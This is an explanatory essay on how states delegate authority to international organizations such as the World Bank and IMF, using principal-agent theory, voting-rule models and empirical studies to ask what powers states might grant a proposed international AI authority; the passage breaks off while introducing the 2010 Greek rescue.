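# How states delegate to international organizations, and what that implies for an international AI authority

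## Delegation, discretion and agency slack

States set up international organizations for work that they cannot do well alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants, tracking epidemics or lending to governments that have run short of foreign currency. An organization needs some authority of its own to do that work, but its permanent staff (the secretariat) may use that authority in ways that some or all of the member states dislike. Political scientists study this problem with principal-agent theory, which they borrowed from economics. The states are the principals and the organization is their agent. The theory covers why principals hand over authority and how they try to keep control of the agent afterwards.

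Delegation is now a practical question for AI. In September 2026, more than twenty leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of Finland. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards for the most capable AI models, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Two days later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift toward global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If states did create such a body, what would they let it do?

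### The terms

In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that lets an agent act on a principal's behalf. A principal must be able both to grant the authority and to revoke it. The US Congress can impeach a president and remove them from office, but that alone does not make it the president's principal. If Congress authorizes the president to write environmental regulations and can later withdraw that authorization, it is the president's principal on environmental regulation. By the same test, a company that lobbies an organization is not its principal, however much influence it has.

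Discretion is the room for choice that the principal deliberately writes into the mandate. An officer who tells a lieutenant to take a hill, and leaves the tactics open, grants much more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault at noon. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, a review of the book that contains the Hawkins chapter, Büthe writes that the more precise the principal's rules are, the less discretion the agent has.

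Autonomy is the range of independent action that remains once all the principal's controls are in place. It exists because control is never perfect, not because anyone designs it. An agent can therefore have wide discretion but little autonomy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. The text of a mandate is thus a poor guide to how free an organization is.

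Agency slack is independent action that the principal does not want. It takes the form of shirking, when the agent puts in too little effort, or slippage, when the agent shifts policy from what the principal prefers toward what it prefers. For example, an inspectorate could shirk by skipping difficult visits, or engage in slippage by shading its findings to promote a policy its staff favor. Autonomy makes slack possible, but an agent can also use its autonomy to do the job well.

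Agency losses, as Hawkins and colleagues use the term, include both the harm that slack does to principals and the resources principals spend on contracts, audits and meetings to try to prevent it. Delegation therefore involves some agency losses even when the agent is perfectly loyal.

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines delegation more broadly, as any case in which two or more states authorize an international body to decide or act. The decisions need not be binding, so a body that only issues advice still holds delegated authority. A G7 summit involves almost none, because the leaders have granted nothing to the group in advance. Bradley and Kelley list eight kinds of authority: to legislate, adjudicate, regulate, monitor and enforce, set agendas, research and advise, implement policy, and pass authority on to someone else. The list helps separate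 the kinds that a single proposal often combines. In the leaders' call, setting standards is closest to regulation and verification is a form of monitoring, and a state could easily want one without the other.

### Why states delegate, and why they hold back

Expertise is the most obvious reason. A body that does the same task repeatedly, using information from many countries, learns things that no single member could. Bradley and Kelley cite Interpol's pooled knowledge of drug and human trafficking as an example.

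States also delegate to make their promises believable. Many agreements commit governments to things they will later be tempted to skip, and their promises are more credible when an outside body can check whether they comply. Delegation also helps resolve disputes, since a court or standing council can apply rules that the parties accepted before they knew who would benefit. It saves money and time as well, because members share the cost of a common program and a specialized body can make ongoing decisions that they would otherwise have to renegotiate every few months.

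None of these benefits strictly requires legal force. Bradley and Kelley point out that nonbinding dispute settlement might even do more good than binding settlement if states were more willing to use it.

Delegation also has drawbacks: a state gives up some control over decisions, has to compromise with other members and with the staff, and faces worse consequences if it later breaks its word. Bradley and Kelley expect these drawbacks to be greatest where the subject touches national security, territory or a government's relations with its own citizens, and smaller for places like the high seas or outer space, where states had less control to begin with. The same commitment can also demand much more of some members than of others. On paper, the Dominican Republic accepts the same nuclear restrictions as Iran, but it had no capacity or wish to build a bomb, so it gives up almost nothing.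 A country without a frontier AI developer would be in much the same position under an AI inspectorate.

Hawkins and colleagues identify two conditions that make delegation less likely for any given level of benefit. The first is that member states want different things, so whatever the agent does will be slack from some member's point of view. The second is a mismatch between voting rules and power. A powerful state that has the same single vote as everyone else must expect to lose decisions that it could have won or ignored outside the organization, so it has little reason to hand over much authority. Giving it more votes eases that worry but gives weaker members reason to doubt that the organization will serve them.

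In public debate, some critics see international organizations as runaway bureaucracies that states no longer control, while others see them as tools rich countries use to get their way. Hawkins and colleagues think both complaints persist because some organizations have wide autonomy and others very little. Guzman and Landsidle are more dismissive of the first complaint. In *The Myth of International Delegation*, they say it is misinformed to think that states have made large delegations that threaten their sovereignty. If they are right, the question is usually why states delegate so little.

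### How states keep control

The standard list of controls, from Kiewiet and McCubbins's 1991 book on the US Congress, has four items: contract design, staff selection, monitoring, and checks between agents. Sanctions are a fifth control, and they make the other four effective. Cortell and Peterson apply the list to international bodies in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*.

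Designing the contract mostly means choosing how far to replace discretion with rules. Members can narrow the list of issues that the agent handles, withhold instruments such as the power to make rules or gather information, or prescribe the procedure for using them. Cortell and Peterson think the most important procedural question is whether staff can use their instruments without specific prior approval from the member states. If they cannot, a broad mandate may mean little in practice. But members cannot write rules for events they do not foresee. The UN Charter lets the Security Council act on any "threat to the peace", a phrase vague enough to cover most surprises, and Bradley and Kelley see that vagueness as one reason why the delegation to the Council is so large.

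Screening and appointment let member states shape an agent's preferences before it starts work. States try to pick people who are competent and whose political leanings they can accept, but these aims can conflict because experts may bring commitments that states did not ask for. Cortell and Peterson argue that staff preferences come largely from professional training and norms, so doctors in a health agency may see themselves as guardians of public health as well as employees of governments. Staff on loan from national governments are less likely to develop such a shared outlook.

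Monitoring and reporting requirements are meant to reduce the agent's information advantage. They take two main forms, which adambrown.info's *Kiewiet and McCubbins the logic of delegation*, a set of reading notes on the 1991 book, describes as police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol the principal audits the agent at random, while with a fire alarm the principal waits for affected third parties to complain. Monitoring costs money, and the agent can manipulate what it reports. A seat on the governing board does not solve this, since board members often know less about the work than the staff who brief them.

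States can create checks between agents by dividing a job among bodies with opposed interests, so that each has a reason to expose or block the others' slack. For example, one office might inspect and a separate panel judge the findings. The danger is that a body with a minor procedural role acquires a veto that the members never meant to give it.

States can sanction an international organization by withholding money, dismissing officials or narrowing its mandate. In the 1990s the United States refused to pay its UN dues until the organization reformed. Individual states have even more leverage over peacekeeping, because the Security Council can authorize a mission but depends on them to volunteer troops. Renegotiating a mandate is fairly easy when every member thinks the organization has gone wrong, but much harder for a single state whose preferences have diverged from the others'.

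That state can still leave. Epstein and O'Halloran (2007), in *Sovereignty and Delegation in International Organizations*, treat the freedom to exit as the main difference between international and domestic delegation. Their leading case is UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The United States left in 1984 and Britain in 1985, after a 1980 report on world communications that both denounced as an attack on press freedom. UNESCO toned down its rhetoric and reorganized over the next decade. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003. This sequence fits the idea that states can discipline an agent by leaving, although one case cannot show how much of the change the withdrawals caused.

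States sometimes deliberately weaken their own controls to make their commitments more credible. When Iran and the United States set up a tribunal to settle claims between them, they allocated its funds in advance so that neither could use funding to put pressure on it later. A government's promise to obey a tribunal is not very credible if the government can cut off its funding whenever it dislikes a ruling.

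### The trade-off in numbers

The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) describes a trade-off in how much discretion a principal should grant an agent. The agent can use its expertise to choose a policy better suited to circumstances, but it may want something different from what the principal wants.

Suppose the principal wants an outcome of 0. The outcome equals the policy plus a shock, which is either +4 or −4 with equal probability. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0. The principal cannot see the shock in advance, so the best fixed rule it can write is to set the policy at 0. The outcome is then +4 or −4, and the loss is 16 either way, which equals the variance of the shock. Other fixed rules do worse. For example, a policy of 1 leads to outcomes of 5 and −3, with losses of 25 and 9, or 17 on average.

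Now add an expert agent who sees the shock before acting and can cancel it, but who prefers the outcome *d*. The agent sets the policy at *d* − 4 when the shock is +4 and at *d* + 4 when it is −4, so the outcome is always *d* and the principal's cost is always *d*². With *d* = 3 the cost is 9, which beats the fixed rule, and the principal delegates. With *d* = 5 the cost is 25, and it refuses. The break-even point is *d* = 4. If the shock grows or shrinks, the same two agents fare differently:

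| Size of the shock | Cost of the fixed rule | Agent with *d* = 3 (cost 9) | Agent with *d* = 5 (cost 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 4 | refuse | refuse |
| ±4 | 16 | delegate | refuse |
| ±6 | 36 | delegate | delegate |

The prediction, then, is that discretion rises with uncertainty and falls with divergence between principal and agent.

The same arithmetic applies to controls. Suppose the shock is the original ±4 and monitoring could hold the agent with *d* = 5 to an outcome of 3. If the monitoring costs 4, the total is 9 + 4 = 13, and delegation becomes worthwhile. If it costs 8, the total is 17, and the fixed rule is again the better choice.

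A limit on discretion can also make delegation worthwhile. Suppose the principal forbids any policy above 4. When the shock is −4, the agent would like to set the policy at 9 but has to stop at 4, so the outcome is 0. When the shock is +4, the agent sets the policy at 1 and gets the outcome it prefers, 5. The average loss is 12.5, less than the 16 under the fixed rule. Laussel and Long (2019) reach a related result for voters and politicians. When voters do not know which way a politician leans, they do best to impose both a floor and a cap and let the politician choose in between. The gap should widen as uncertainty about the state of the world grows.

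Squaring the distance makes the principal averse to risk, but this matters little to the result. If the loss were simply the distance, it would be 4 under the fixed rule and *d* under the agent, with the same break-even point. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) find more generally that few results in this literature need risk aversion. Many do need a less noticed assumption, that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the principal picks. Suppose some familiar policy reliably produces an outcome of 2. Its loss, using squared distance again, is 4, so the principal now turns down even the agent with *d* = 3. Uncertainty therefore favors delegation only where the principal has no safe and tolerable option of its own.

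The example also has a single principal, whereas every international organization has several. Epstein and O'Halloran model an organization whose members each gain more as others join, and each stays only while membership is better than staying out. In their model, the organization would collapse if certain members left. Its authority can extend only as far as the least internationally minded of those members will tolerate, whatever the average level of agreement among all members.

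## How several states control one agent

Members of an international organization rarely want the same thing from it, so how well they control its staff depends on their voting rules and on whether a dissatisfied state can act alone or must first win over other members.

### Collective and multiple principals

Several states form a collective principal if they must agree among themselves before instructing the agent through one joint decision. They are multiple principals if each has a separate contract with the agent. Lyne, Nielson and Tierney used this distinction in a 2006 chapter on development aid, and Tierney's *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (2008) explains why it matters for control.

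The European Commission has multiple principals, the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, and either can act against it without the other's consent. In 1999 the Parliament pushed all the commissioners into resigning at once by threatening censure. The voters of an electoral district, by contrast, are a collective principal. Tierney borrows an example from the political scientist David Lake, a liberal Democrat in a heavily Republican district who disliked how his representative voted. Most voters in the district wanted those votes, so the representative was not shirking, and Lake could not remove the representative on his own.

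Most states are in Lake's position in most of the organizations they belong to. A state can complain, lobby or quit, but it cannot by itself dismiss the organization's head or give the staff a new instruction. If the members cannot agree on a new instruction, the old one stands. By contrast, when an agent has multiple principals, each of them can reward or punish it without the others' agreement, and their instructions may contradict each other.

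The distinction also affects what counts as agency slack. If the principal is the group, slack should be judged by comparing what the agent did with what the group last decided, so one member's anger is not evidence that the agent has disobeyed. Tierney thinks political scientists often mistakenly treat every member of a group as a separate principal, and that politicians make the same mistake when they call an organization disloyal for ignoring their government's demands.

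Tierney determines whom an organization answers to by looking at who can lawfully change its instructions. If NATO's council has given authority to a military commander, all council members must agree to change the commander's orders. At the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, members holding a majority of shares can change the instructions, and in 2008 as few as eight of the 181 member states could have formed that majority. At the World Health Organization (WHO), each member has one vote, and a simple majority can change the instructions.

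Some members can also keep more control than others. Amending the basic rules of the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund takes 85 percent of the votes, and only the United States holds more than 15 percent, so it alone can block an amendment without help from other members. In Tierney's view, the United States has delegated authority over how the Bank distributes aid but never over the Bank's fundamental rules.

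An organization can answer both to its members as a group and to individual donors. WHO members decide jointly on its general program, but a donor that signs its own agreement to fund a particular activity becomes a separate principal for that money. A state that keeps losing votes therefore has a reason to offer money with conditions attached.

All this assumes that formal rules have real effects. Tierney prefers to work with formal rules partly because they are written down before the events a researcher wants to explain, whereas the researcher can easily find an informal rule afterwards that fits the case. But he accepts that the approach will make wrong predictions if an organization's staff respond mainly to bribes, narrow lobby groups or large commercial banks.

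### Three states and one agent

Suppose states A, B and C jointly oversee an inspectorate whose rules can range in strictness from 0 to 10. A wants 2, B wants 5, C wants 8, and the inspectorate, their agent, wants 7. The existing rules are at 1. All four prefer rules closer to their own ideal, and dislike rules that are too strict as much as rules that are too lenient by the same amount.

If a simple majority can amend the rules freely, the result is 5, regardless of what the agent wants. A and B prefer 5 to anything stricter, and B and C prefer it to anything laxer.

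Now suppose the agent sets the rules itself, and the members can replace its decision only if all three agree on an alternative. This is an override rule, under which the agent may act unless its members vote to stop it. If the agent chooses 7, that decision stands, because A and B want a lower number, C wants 8, and all three would have to agree on a change. Any policy from 2 to 8 would also survive, because every change within that range makes either A or C worse off.

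Under an approval rule, the agent may act only after its members have voted for the action. Suppose the vote must again be unanimous. A compares each proposal with the existing rules, which are one point away from its ideal of 2, so it will accept nothing above 3. B would accept anything up to 9, and C anything stricter than the existing rules. The agent proposes 3, and the members approve it.

Both rules require the same three states to be unanimous, yet one produces 7 and the other 3 because they treat disagreement differently. If the states disagree, the agent's decision stands under the override rule, while the status quo remains under the approval rule.

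The two rules also respond to rivalry in opposite ways. In the table, B stays at 5, the agent at 7 and the existing rules at 1, while A and C move further apart:

| What A, B and C want | Majority can amend | Unanimity needed to override | Unanimity needed to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The further apart the members' preferences are, the more freedom the agent has under the override rule and the less it has under the approval rule. In the top row the members are close together and all three prefer 6 to 7, so under the override rule the agent has to stop at 6. As they move apart, the range of decisions they cannot agree to reverse widens from 4–6 to 1–9 in the bottom row. Under the approval rule, the agent can change nothing in the bottom row, because A is happy with the existing rules and vetoes every change.

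The result in the top right corner is 7, which is stricter than any member wants, because only the agent can draft proposals and the members can only accept or reject them. A, which wants 4, finds 7 no worse than the existing 1. If the members could rewrite the draft before voting, they would settle somewhere between 4 and 6. Drafting power also matters under majority voting. In the original example, the agent would get 7 instead of 5 if the members could vote only yes or no on its proposal, because B and C both prefer 7 to the existing rules.

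What A will accept also depends on the existing rules. If they were at 0, A would accept up to 4. The most reluctant member will let the agent do more when it is less satisfied with the existing rules.

With multiple principals, A has leverage that it lacks under the override rule. Suppose that each state pays a third of the agent's budget under a separate agreement, and stops paying if the policy is more than 3 points from that state's ideal. The agent loses A's money if it sets the policy at 7, but keeps all its funding if it sets the policy at 5. It has to decide whether two points of strictness are worth a third of its budget, and A can force that choice without asking B or C.

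Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto the creation of an agent, and any of them can later veto a change to its mandate. Tierney argues that the veto makes it hard for the Council to delegate but then protects the agent from individual members, as it did the weapons inspectors in Iraq. Similarly, if the United States and China jointly controlled an AI authority and each had a veto, it would be hard for them to delegate to it, but neither could then change its mandate alone.

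### When states can bargain or leave

The example assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. If the agent misjudged what A wants and proposed 4 under the approval rule, it would end up with 1. The example also assumes that states lose nothing by casting a vote, that a state votes yes when it is indifferent, that the agent cares only about policy, and that the states cannot pay each other, trade votes on other issues or leave.

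Side payments weaken the effect of rivalry under both rules. Suppose a state loses one unit of money for each point between the policy and its ideal. Under the approval rule, a move from 1 to 7 costs A 4 units and benefits C by 6. C can pay A 4 units for its vote and still be 2 better off, so the agent gets a policy of 7 instead of 3. Under the override rule, a cut from 7 to 5 benefits A and B by 2 units each and costs C 2. A and B can pay C 2 units for its consent and still be 2 better off between them, so the policy falls to 5. The payment could be aid, market access or anything else that A or C values, but the state that sells its vote has to trust the others to pay.

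Bargaining over several issues at once can have a similar effect. If A wants technical help with its power stations and C can easily provide it, C may be able to trade that help for a concession from A on inspections. But adding issues can also make majority rule unstable, because there may no longer be a middle position that beats all the others. Suppose the three states vote on how to divide a budget of 10. A and B can agree to take 5 each. C can then offer A 6 and keep 4, after which B can offer C an even split, and so on without end. An agent that controls the order of the votes can have a lot of influence over which split is finally adopted.

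A threat to leave gives a state some control that it doesn't have under the voting rules. Suppose membership is worth 4 units to A, before subtracting its losses from policies it dislikes. A will then stay in the organization at any policy up to 6 and leave at 7. If the agent needs A's money or access to A's facilities, it will stop at 6 even though A cannot override it. Under the approval rule, the threat can help C instead, if A would rather accept stricter rules than have C leave. The threat has little effect if neither the agent nor the other members would lose much when the state left.

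Carnegie and Clark (2020) looked for this kind of accommodation in World Bank reforms between 1944 and 2018. They find that international organizations tend to reward the allies of their major stakeholders in normal times, but make concessions to other countries when the organization is performing badly, to prevent unrest and departures. Formal votes alone would not predict these concessions, since poor performance does not give weaker members more votes.

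### The World Bank's environmental reforms

The best-known test of whether states control an organization as a group concerns the World Bank. In the 1980s environmentalists attacked the Bank for financing projects such as Polonoroeste, which paved a highway into the Brazilian Amazon and drew in settlers who cleared large areas of forest. By 1984 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had begun examining the development banks' environmental record. The United States was the Bank's largest shareholder but held far less than half of the votes.

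If the United States could direct the Bank alone, lending should have changed when Washington demanded it. If the shareholders were a collective principal, lending should have changed only once enough of the others had joined the United States to form a winning coalition on the board. Until then, the staff could have continued lending much as before, despite American complaints.

Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, examined the Bank's institutional reforms and lending patterns from 1980 to 2000, a period that includes years before and after the main reforms. The Bank set up a central environment department in 1987 and in 1989 began requiring environmental assessments of its projects. In 1993 it created an Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people who believe a project has harmed them. These reforms correspond closely to the standard controls.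 The new specialists change the makeup of the staff, the assessments add a procedural check, and the panel is a fire alarm.

Nielson and Tierney found that World Bank lending changed once a sufficient coalition of member states demanded it. Their work included the first statistical analysis of the Bank's environmental lending, according to *Study finds World Bank greener despite critics' claims*, a BYU News article published by Nielson's university. Nielson said in the article that the data suggested "wholesale changes" in the Bank's practices. The result counts against two popular complaints about international organizations, that they are mere tools of their member states and that their members cannot control them. The Bank's staff had drifted from what member states wanted, but the members were able to bring it back into line.

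Ideas about the environment were changing in the same years among donor governments, the Bank's staff and some borrowers, so it is hard to tell from timing alone whether the staff changed their lending because the board had tightened its controls or because they had changed their minds. Activists could have influenced the staff directly as well as through governments. Tierney himself says that a few positive results reveal little, because rival theories may predict the same thing, and that confidence should come from many such studies.

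A later study, *Controlling Coalitions* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney 2009), helps to separate the coalition's influence from that of its most powerful members. It examines social lending, meaning loans for health, education and safety nets. The multilateral development banks, including the World Bank, increased this lending dramatically after 1985, although the great powers' preferences on social policy barely changed between 1980 and 2000. The increase is therefore hard to attribute to a change in US preferences, and Lyne and colleagues explain it by coalitions among the wider membership. The social lending case seems better evidence for a collective principal than the environmental case, where the largest shareholder itself demanded the change.

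The political scientist Tamar Gutner raised a different objection to the environmental study, that practice lagged behind policy. In *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance*, Gutner (2005) observes that the Bank's environmental performance remained uneven after numerous reforms. She considers principal-agent theory a potentially powerful way to explain such gaps, but thinks it has to allow for what she calls antinomic delegation, in which states give an organization tasks that conflict with one another or are very hard to carry out.

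The Bank's members wanted it to lend for economic growth and also to protect the environment. An official who holds up a road to study its effect on a forest serves one of these aims at the expense of the other. Approving the road is not obviously slack, because the states asked for roads too. Better monitoring would not solve the problem, since the states' instructions conflict. Gutner also points out that the Bank is a principal as well as an agent. Borrowing governments carry out the projects it finances, so a project can go wrong even when the Bank's staff do exactly what the board wants.

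Gutner pressed the criticism in a separate comment on the 2003 article, questioning how new its model was and criticizing its methods and data. Nielson and Tierney replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005). They clarified what they saw as their contribution, offered solutions to the research problems she had raised, and welcomed her support for the principal-agent approach. The two sides disagree less than the exchange might suggest, and both could be right, because they are mostly explaining different things. Nielson and Tierney explain why the Bank's loans changed, while Gutner asks why its environmental performance did not improve more consistently.

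Coalitions may help produce the conflicting tasks that Gutner describes. If C wants environmental safeguards and A wants more lending, the easiest way to get both votes is to put both aims in the mandate and leave the staff to reconcile them. That would settle the board's dispute but give the staff a choice that the members never meant to delegate.

*Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, a study of efforts to strengthen government institutions, including environmental ones, reports little evidence that outside assistance systematically improves how such institutions perform in developing countries. This is so despite decades of growing pressure on donors and recipients to deliver measurable results. A shift in the kinds of loans a bank makes is therefore weak evidence of a cleaner environment.

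Denly (2021), in *Multilateral Foreign Aid*, challenges the view that staff have only as much freedom as states give them. He argues that staff at the development banks gained more than that, partly through outside shocks and partly because they had helped design the institutions' procedures. He thinks states find it especially hard to monitor and control long-term work such as lending. By the time a project's results are visible, the coalition that voted for a change of policy may no longer exist.

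## The International Monetary Fund: weighted votes and informal influence

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. Like the World Bank, it gives its largest shareholders the most votes. Political scientists have used its detailed loan records to work out who decides in practice: the staff who design the loans, the big shareholders as a group, or the United States alone.

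### From governments to staff

Each of the IMF's 191 members appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. All powers formally belong to the Board of Governors. According to the IMF, this board normally meets once a year and may delegate all but certain reserved powers. It has delegated most of its powers to an Executive Board of 25 Directors, which meets several times a week and works largely from papers that the staff prepare. The Executive Board selects a Managing Director, by tradition a European, who chairs its meetings and heads the staff.

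A few large members have their own Director, while the rest form groups that each share one. A Director who represents a group must cast all of the group's votes the same way, so a small country can lose an argument within its group before the Board meets.

A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the sum it pays in, which reflects the size of its economy. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, the quota also determines access to loans. The United States has about 17.4 percent of the quotas but only 16.5 percent of the votes, because the IMF splits about 5.5 percent of all votes equally among its members.

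The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that the IMF can approve a loan by simple majority but needs 70 or 85 percent of the votes for major decisions. The United States can block amendments to the founding treaty because they require 85 percent, and the same rule covers quota increases. Japan, China and Germany each hold between 5.5 and 6.5 percent of the quotas, according to the data site Intelpoint, so all three would have to vote together to match the United States' veto.

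This veto does not cover loans. Under the formal rules, the other members could approve or refuse a loan over American objections, so if the United States controls individual loans, it must do so by other means.

### How a loan is made

An IMF program consists of a loan and a set of conditions. Performance criteria are targets, such as a minimum level of foreign reserves, that the borrower must meet before each new payment. Prior actions are steps it must take before the Board will approve the loan. Benchmarks are conditions it can miss without automatically stopping the payments.

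The founding treaty did not specify any of this. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) traces the use of loan conditions to American insistence, over the objections of the other members. In the 1970s, 26 percent of the money the IMF paid out carried substantial conditions, but by the end of the 1980s the share was 66 percent.

The staff have to balance two dangers when they set the terms of a loan. If they lend too little or demand too much, the country may default and spread the crisis to others. If they lend generously on easy terms, governments and banks may take more risks in future because they expect another rescue. Economic formulas do not fully determine the terms. *Master or Servant* (Copelovitch 2008, a conference paper that became a journal article in 2010) shows how widely loan sizes vary. Russia's 1999 loan was 56 percent of its quota, while Uruguay's in 2002 was 694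 percent. Argentina alone received ten loans between 1984 and 2003, ranging from 47 to 527 percent of its quota.

A staff team visits the country, negotiates the program with its government and drafts the proposal. The Board cannot approve a program that the staff have not proposed. It can legally amend proposals but almost never does, partly because the borrower has already agreed to the terms. Directors usually reach a consensus without a formal vote, though they all know how many votes each one has.

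Directors also do not see the confidential briefs that tell the negotiators how far they may go. IMF officials told Stone that this secrecy protects the IMF's bargaining position, since a Director could reveal the staff's bottom line to the borrower. The Board therefore gives the staff wide discretion over individual programs and forgoes some of the information it would need to supervise them.

In the example of three states and one agent, an agent that drafts proposals for a yes-or-no vote can get much of what it wants. The IMF's staff seem to be in that position, but the Board's record of approvals does not prove that they are getting their way. They may be proposing only what the large shareholders have already agreed to accept. To tell the difference, researchers have to compare loans in which the shareholders wanted different things.

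### When the largest shareholders disagree

Copelovitch made this comparison with 197 short-term loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003. He treated the five largest shareholders at the time (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France) as a collective principal. Together they held about 39 percent of the votes, and he thought the Board was very unlikely to approve a loan against their wishes.

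He needed to measure how much these governments cared about each borrower and how far their interests diverged. He measured financial interests by the amount each country's commercial banks had lent to the borrower. His index of divergence ranges from 0, when banks in all five countries have lent the same amount, to about 224, when one country's banks have made all the loans. He measured geopolitical interests in a similar way, using how often the borrower voted with each of the five in the UN General Assembly.

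Disagreement could plausibly have three effects. Reluctant governments might demand a smaller loan or tougher conditions in return for their support. The five might instead trade favors, each backing loans to the others' preferred borrowers. Or the staff might exploit the division to do what they thought best.

Copelovitch found evidence for the first two. Loans were smaller when bank lending was concentrated in a few of the five countries, but only if the five's combined lending to the borrower was at or above the median. Divergence in UN voting went with larger loans, again only for borrowers with relatively close ties to the five as a group. He interprets the first result as conflict within the Board and the second as vote trading. Where the five had little at stake, their disagreements had no measurable effect on loan size, and he infers that the staff had more freedom.

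That inference is the weakest part of the argument. Showing that five governments lacked influence does not show what the staff wanted or whether they got it. Copelovitch does have some evidence about the staff's motives. In his data, loans were smaller during reviews of the quotas, contrary to the theory that IMF staff push large loans at those times to use up the available money and make the case for more.

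The five governments affected loan conditions much less than loan size. Their disagreements made no significant difference to the total number of conditions or the number of prior actions. This is what one would expect if governments bargain over the size of the loan and leave most of the technical detail to economists.

Martin (2009), in *Distribution, information, and delegation to international organizations*, traces the staff's autonomy to divergent preferences among the Executive Directors and to information that only the staff have. Directors also change jobs more often than the staff they oversee, which adds to the staff's advantage. When Directors disagree and know less than the staff, they are more likely to accept what the staff propose. The staff can also withhold a program if they expect to dislike what the Board would do with it.

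Stone, by contrast, thinks the IMF has wide autonomy because its main shareholders agree on what it is for. They all want stable finances and open markets, and they recruit economists who want the same. States delegate less where they expect lasting conflict, as they do over trade. The World Trade Organization, for example, can judge disputes under existing rules but cannot make new ones. The two explanations are compatible if shared aims persuade states to grant broad authority, and later disagreements over particular borrowers give the staff more discretion. But Copelovitch's results suggest a limit to Martin's argument. When the largest shareholders cared a lot about a borrower, their disagreements led them to bargain with each other rather than simply freeing the staff.

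### Informal governance

The United States has no veto over IMF loans, but Stone argues that it can control them through informal governance. In his account, an organization has formal rules that apply in ordinary times, and informal practices that let its most powerful member take temporary control when its important interests are at stake. The other members accept this as long as it does not happen too often, because without that option the United States would have less reason to work through the organization at all.

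Secrecy keeps most Directors out of loan negotiations, but not the United States, which may shape a proposal before it reaches the Board. The US Director routinely interviewed the heads of staff missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior Treasury officials involved themselves in the details of programs for Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The IMF has its headquarters in Washington, and no other member has as many officials available to follow its work.

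Stone tested this idea with IMF records for 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on public debt or bank reform, and counted how many applied to a borrower at each of 2,794 dates. The average program had about six categories under review at a time. He measured a country's importance to the United States by the amount of US aid it received.

Countries receiving US aid were 39 percent more likely to have a program approved. Aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect. More US aid also went with conditions in fewer categories, but only for borrowers at least as financially vulnerable as the average. For a highly vulnerable country with a capable administration, a one-standard-deviation increase in US aid cut the number of categories by a third, which would take a typical program from six to four. Stone thinks governments save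 their influence in Washington for emergencies.

Among countries that received no US aid, vulnerability made no difference to the conditions the IMF imposed. This counts against the view of the IMF as a bureaucracy trying to expand its own power. Desperate governments are the easiest to impose conditions on, so if the staff wanted as many conditions as possible, the more vulnerable countries should have received more of them.

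Richer or better-run countries might attract both US aid and lighter conditions, but Stone controlled for income and administrative capacity. There is also no obvious reason why an unmeasured difference of that kind would matter only in vulnerable countries. However, aid records show which countries were important to the United States but not what American officials asked the IMF to do.

Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know*, argue that researchers have exaggerated American control. Many studies measure closeness to the United States by votes in the UN General Assembly. Between 1981 and 2017, a borrower's distance from the United States on this measure had a correlation of only −0.07 with the size of its loan and −0.03 with the extent of its conditions. When Copelovitch and Powers measured closeness by shared treaties or shared memberships of international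 organizations instead, some of the estimated effects changed sign. Average closeness to the five large shareholders often predicted lending just as well as closeness to the United States alone did.

This criticism affects Stone's result less than most, because his result depends on aid. UN voting had no significant effect in his own analysis either. The criticism affects Copelovitch's earlier finding about vote trading more, since he measured geopolitical disagreement by UN votes, but it doesn't apply to his finding about bank lending.

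The two sides also disagree about whether American power outside the IMF strengthens or weakens American influence inside it. In a 2011 book, Stone treated the ability to act outside the IMF as a source of leverage, since other members want to keep the United States engaged. Copelovitch and Powers think this ability can weaken American influence. The United States can rescue a country itself with a direct loan or a central bank credit line, and other members often complain that it should do more of this before turning to the IMF.

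### The influence of outside lenders

Private banks and aid donors can influence an IMF program without being the IMF's principals. An IMF loan usually covers only part of what a country needs, and the program may fail if nobody supplies the rest. Gould (2003) argues in *Money Talks* that the outside lenders who fill this gap gain leverage over the program's conditions.

Gould's 2006 book of the same title extends the argument to 249 programs between 1952 and 1995. Donor governments tend to want light conditions for countries they favor, while banks want conditions that help them collect their debts. In Turkey in 1978, commercial banks organized themselves informally, and IMF staff considered the banks' support for the conditions essential. In Brazil in 1965, the United States pushed for a program that the staff opposed and got them to accept much weaker conditions than they had first proposed.

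The archival cases are stronger evidence than the statistics on banks. Gould measured the banks' influence by whether a country was rescheduling its debts, but rescheduling happens in a debt crisis, when the IMF might add bank-friendly conditions anyway. The cases show that whoever provides the rest of the money can influence the program, whether or not they have a vote. In Gould's Brazilian example, a government used both its aid and its position inside the IMF, which makes the two kinds of influence hard to separate.

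### Greece in 2010

By the spring of 2010, investors would no longer lend to the Greek government at rates it could afford. The euro-area governments and the IMF prepared a €110 billion rescue. The IMF's share was €30 billion, about 32 times Greece's quota.

The IMF had adopted stricter rules for such large loans in 2002, after Argentina's default. One rule required a high probability that the borrower could sustain its debt. A country that failed this test was supposed to restructure its debt, by getting creditors to accept less money or later payment, before the IMF would lend that much.

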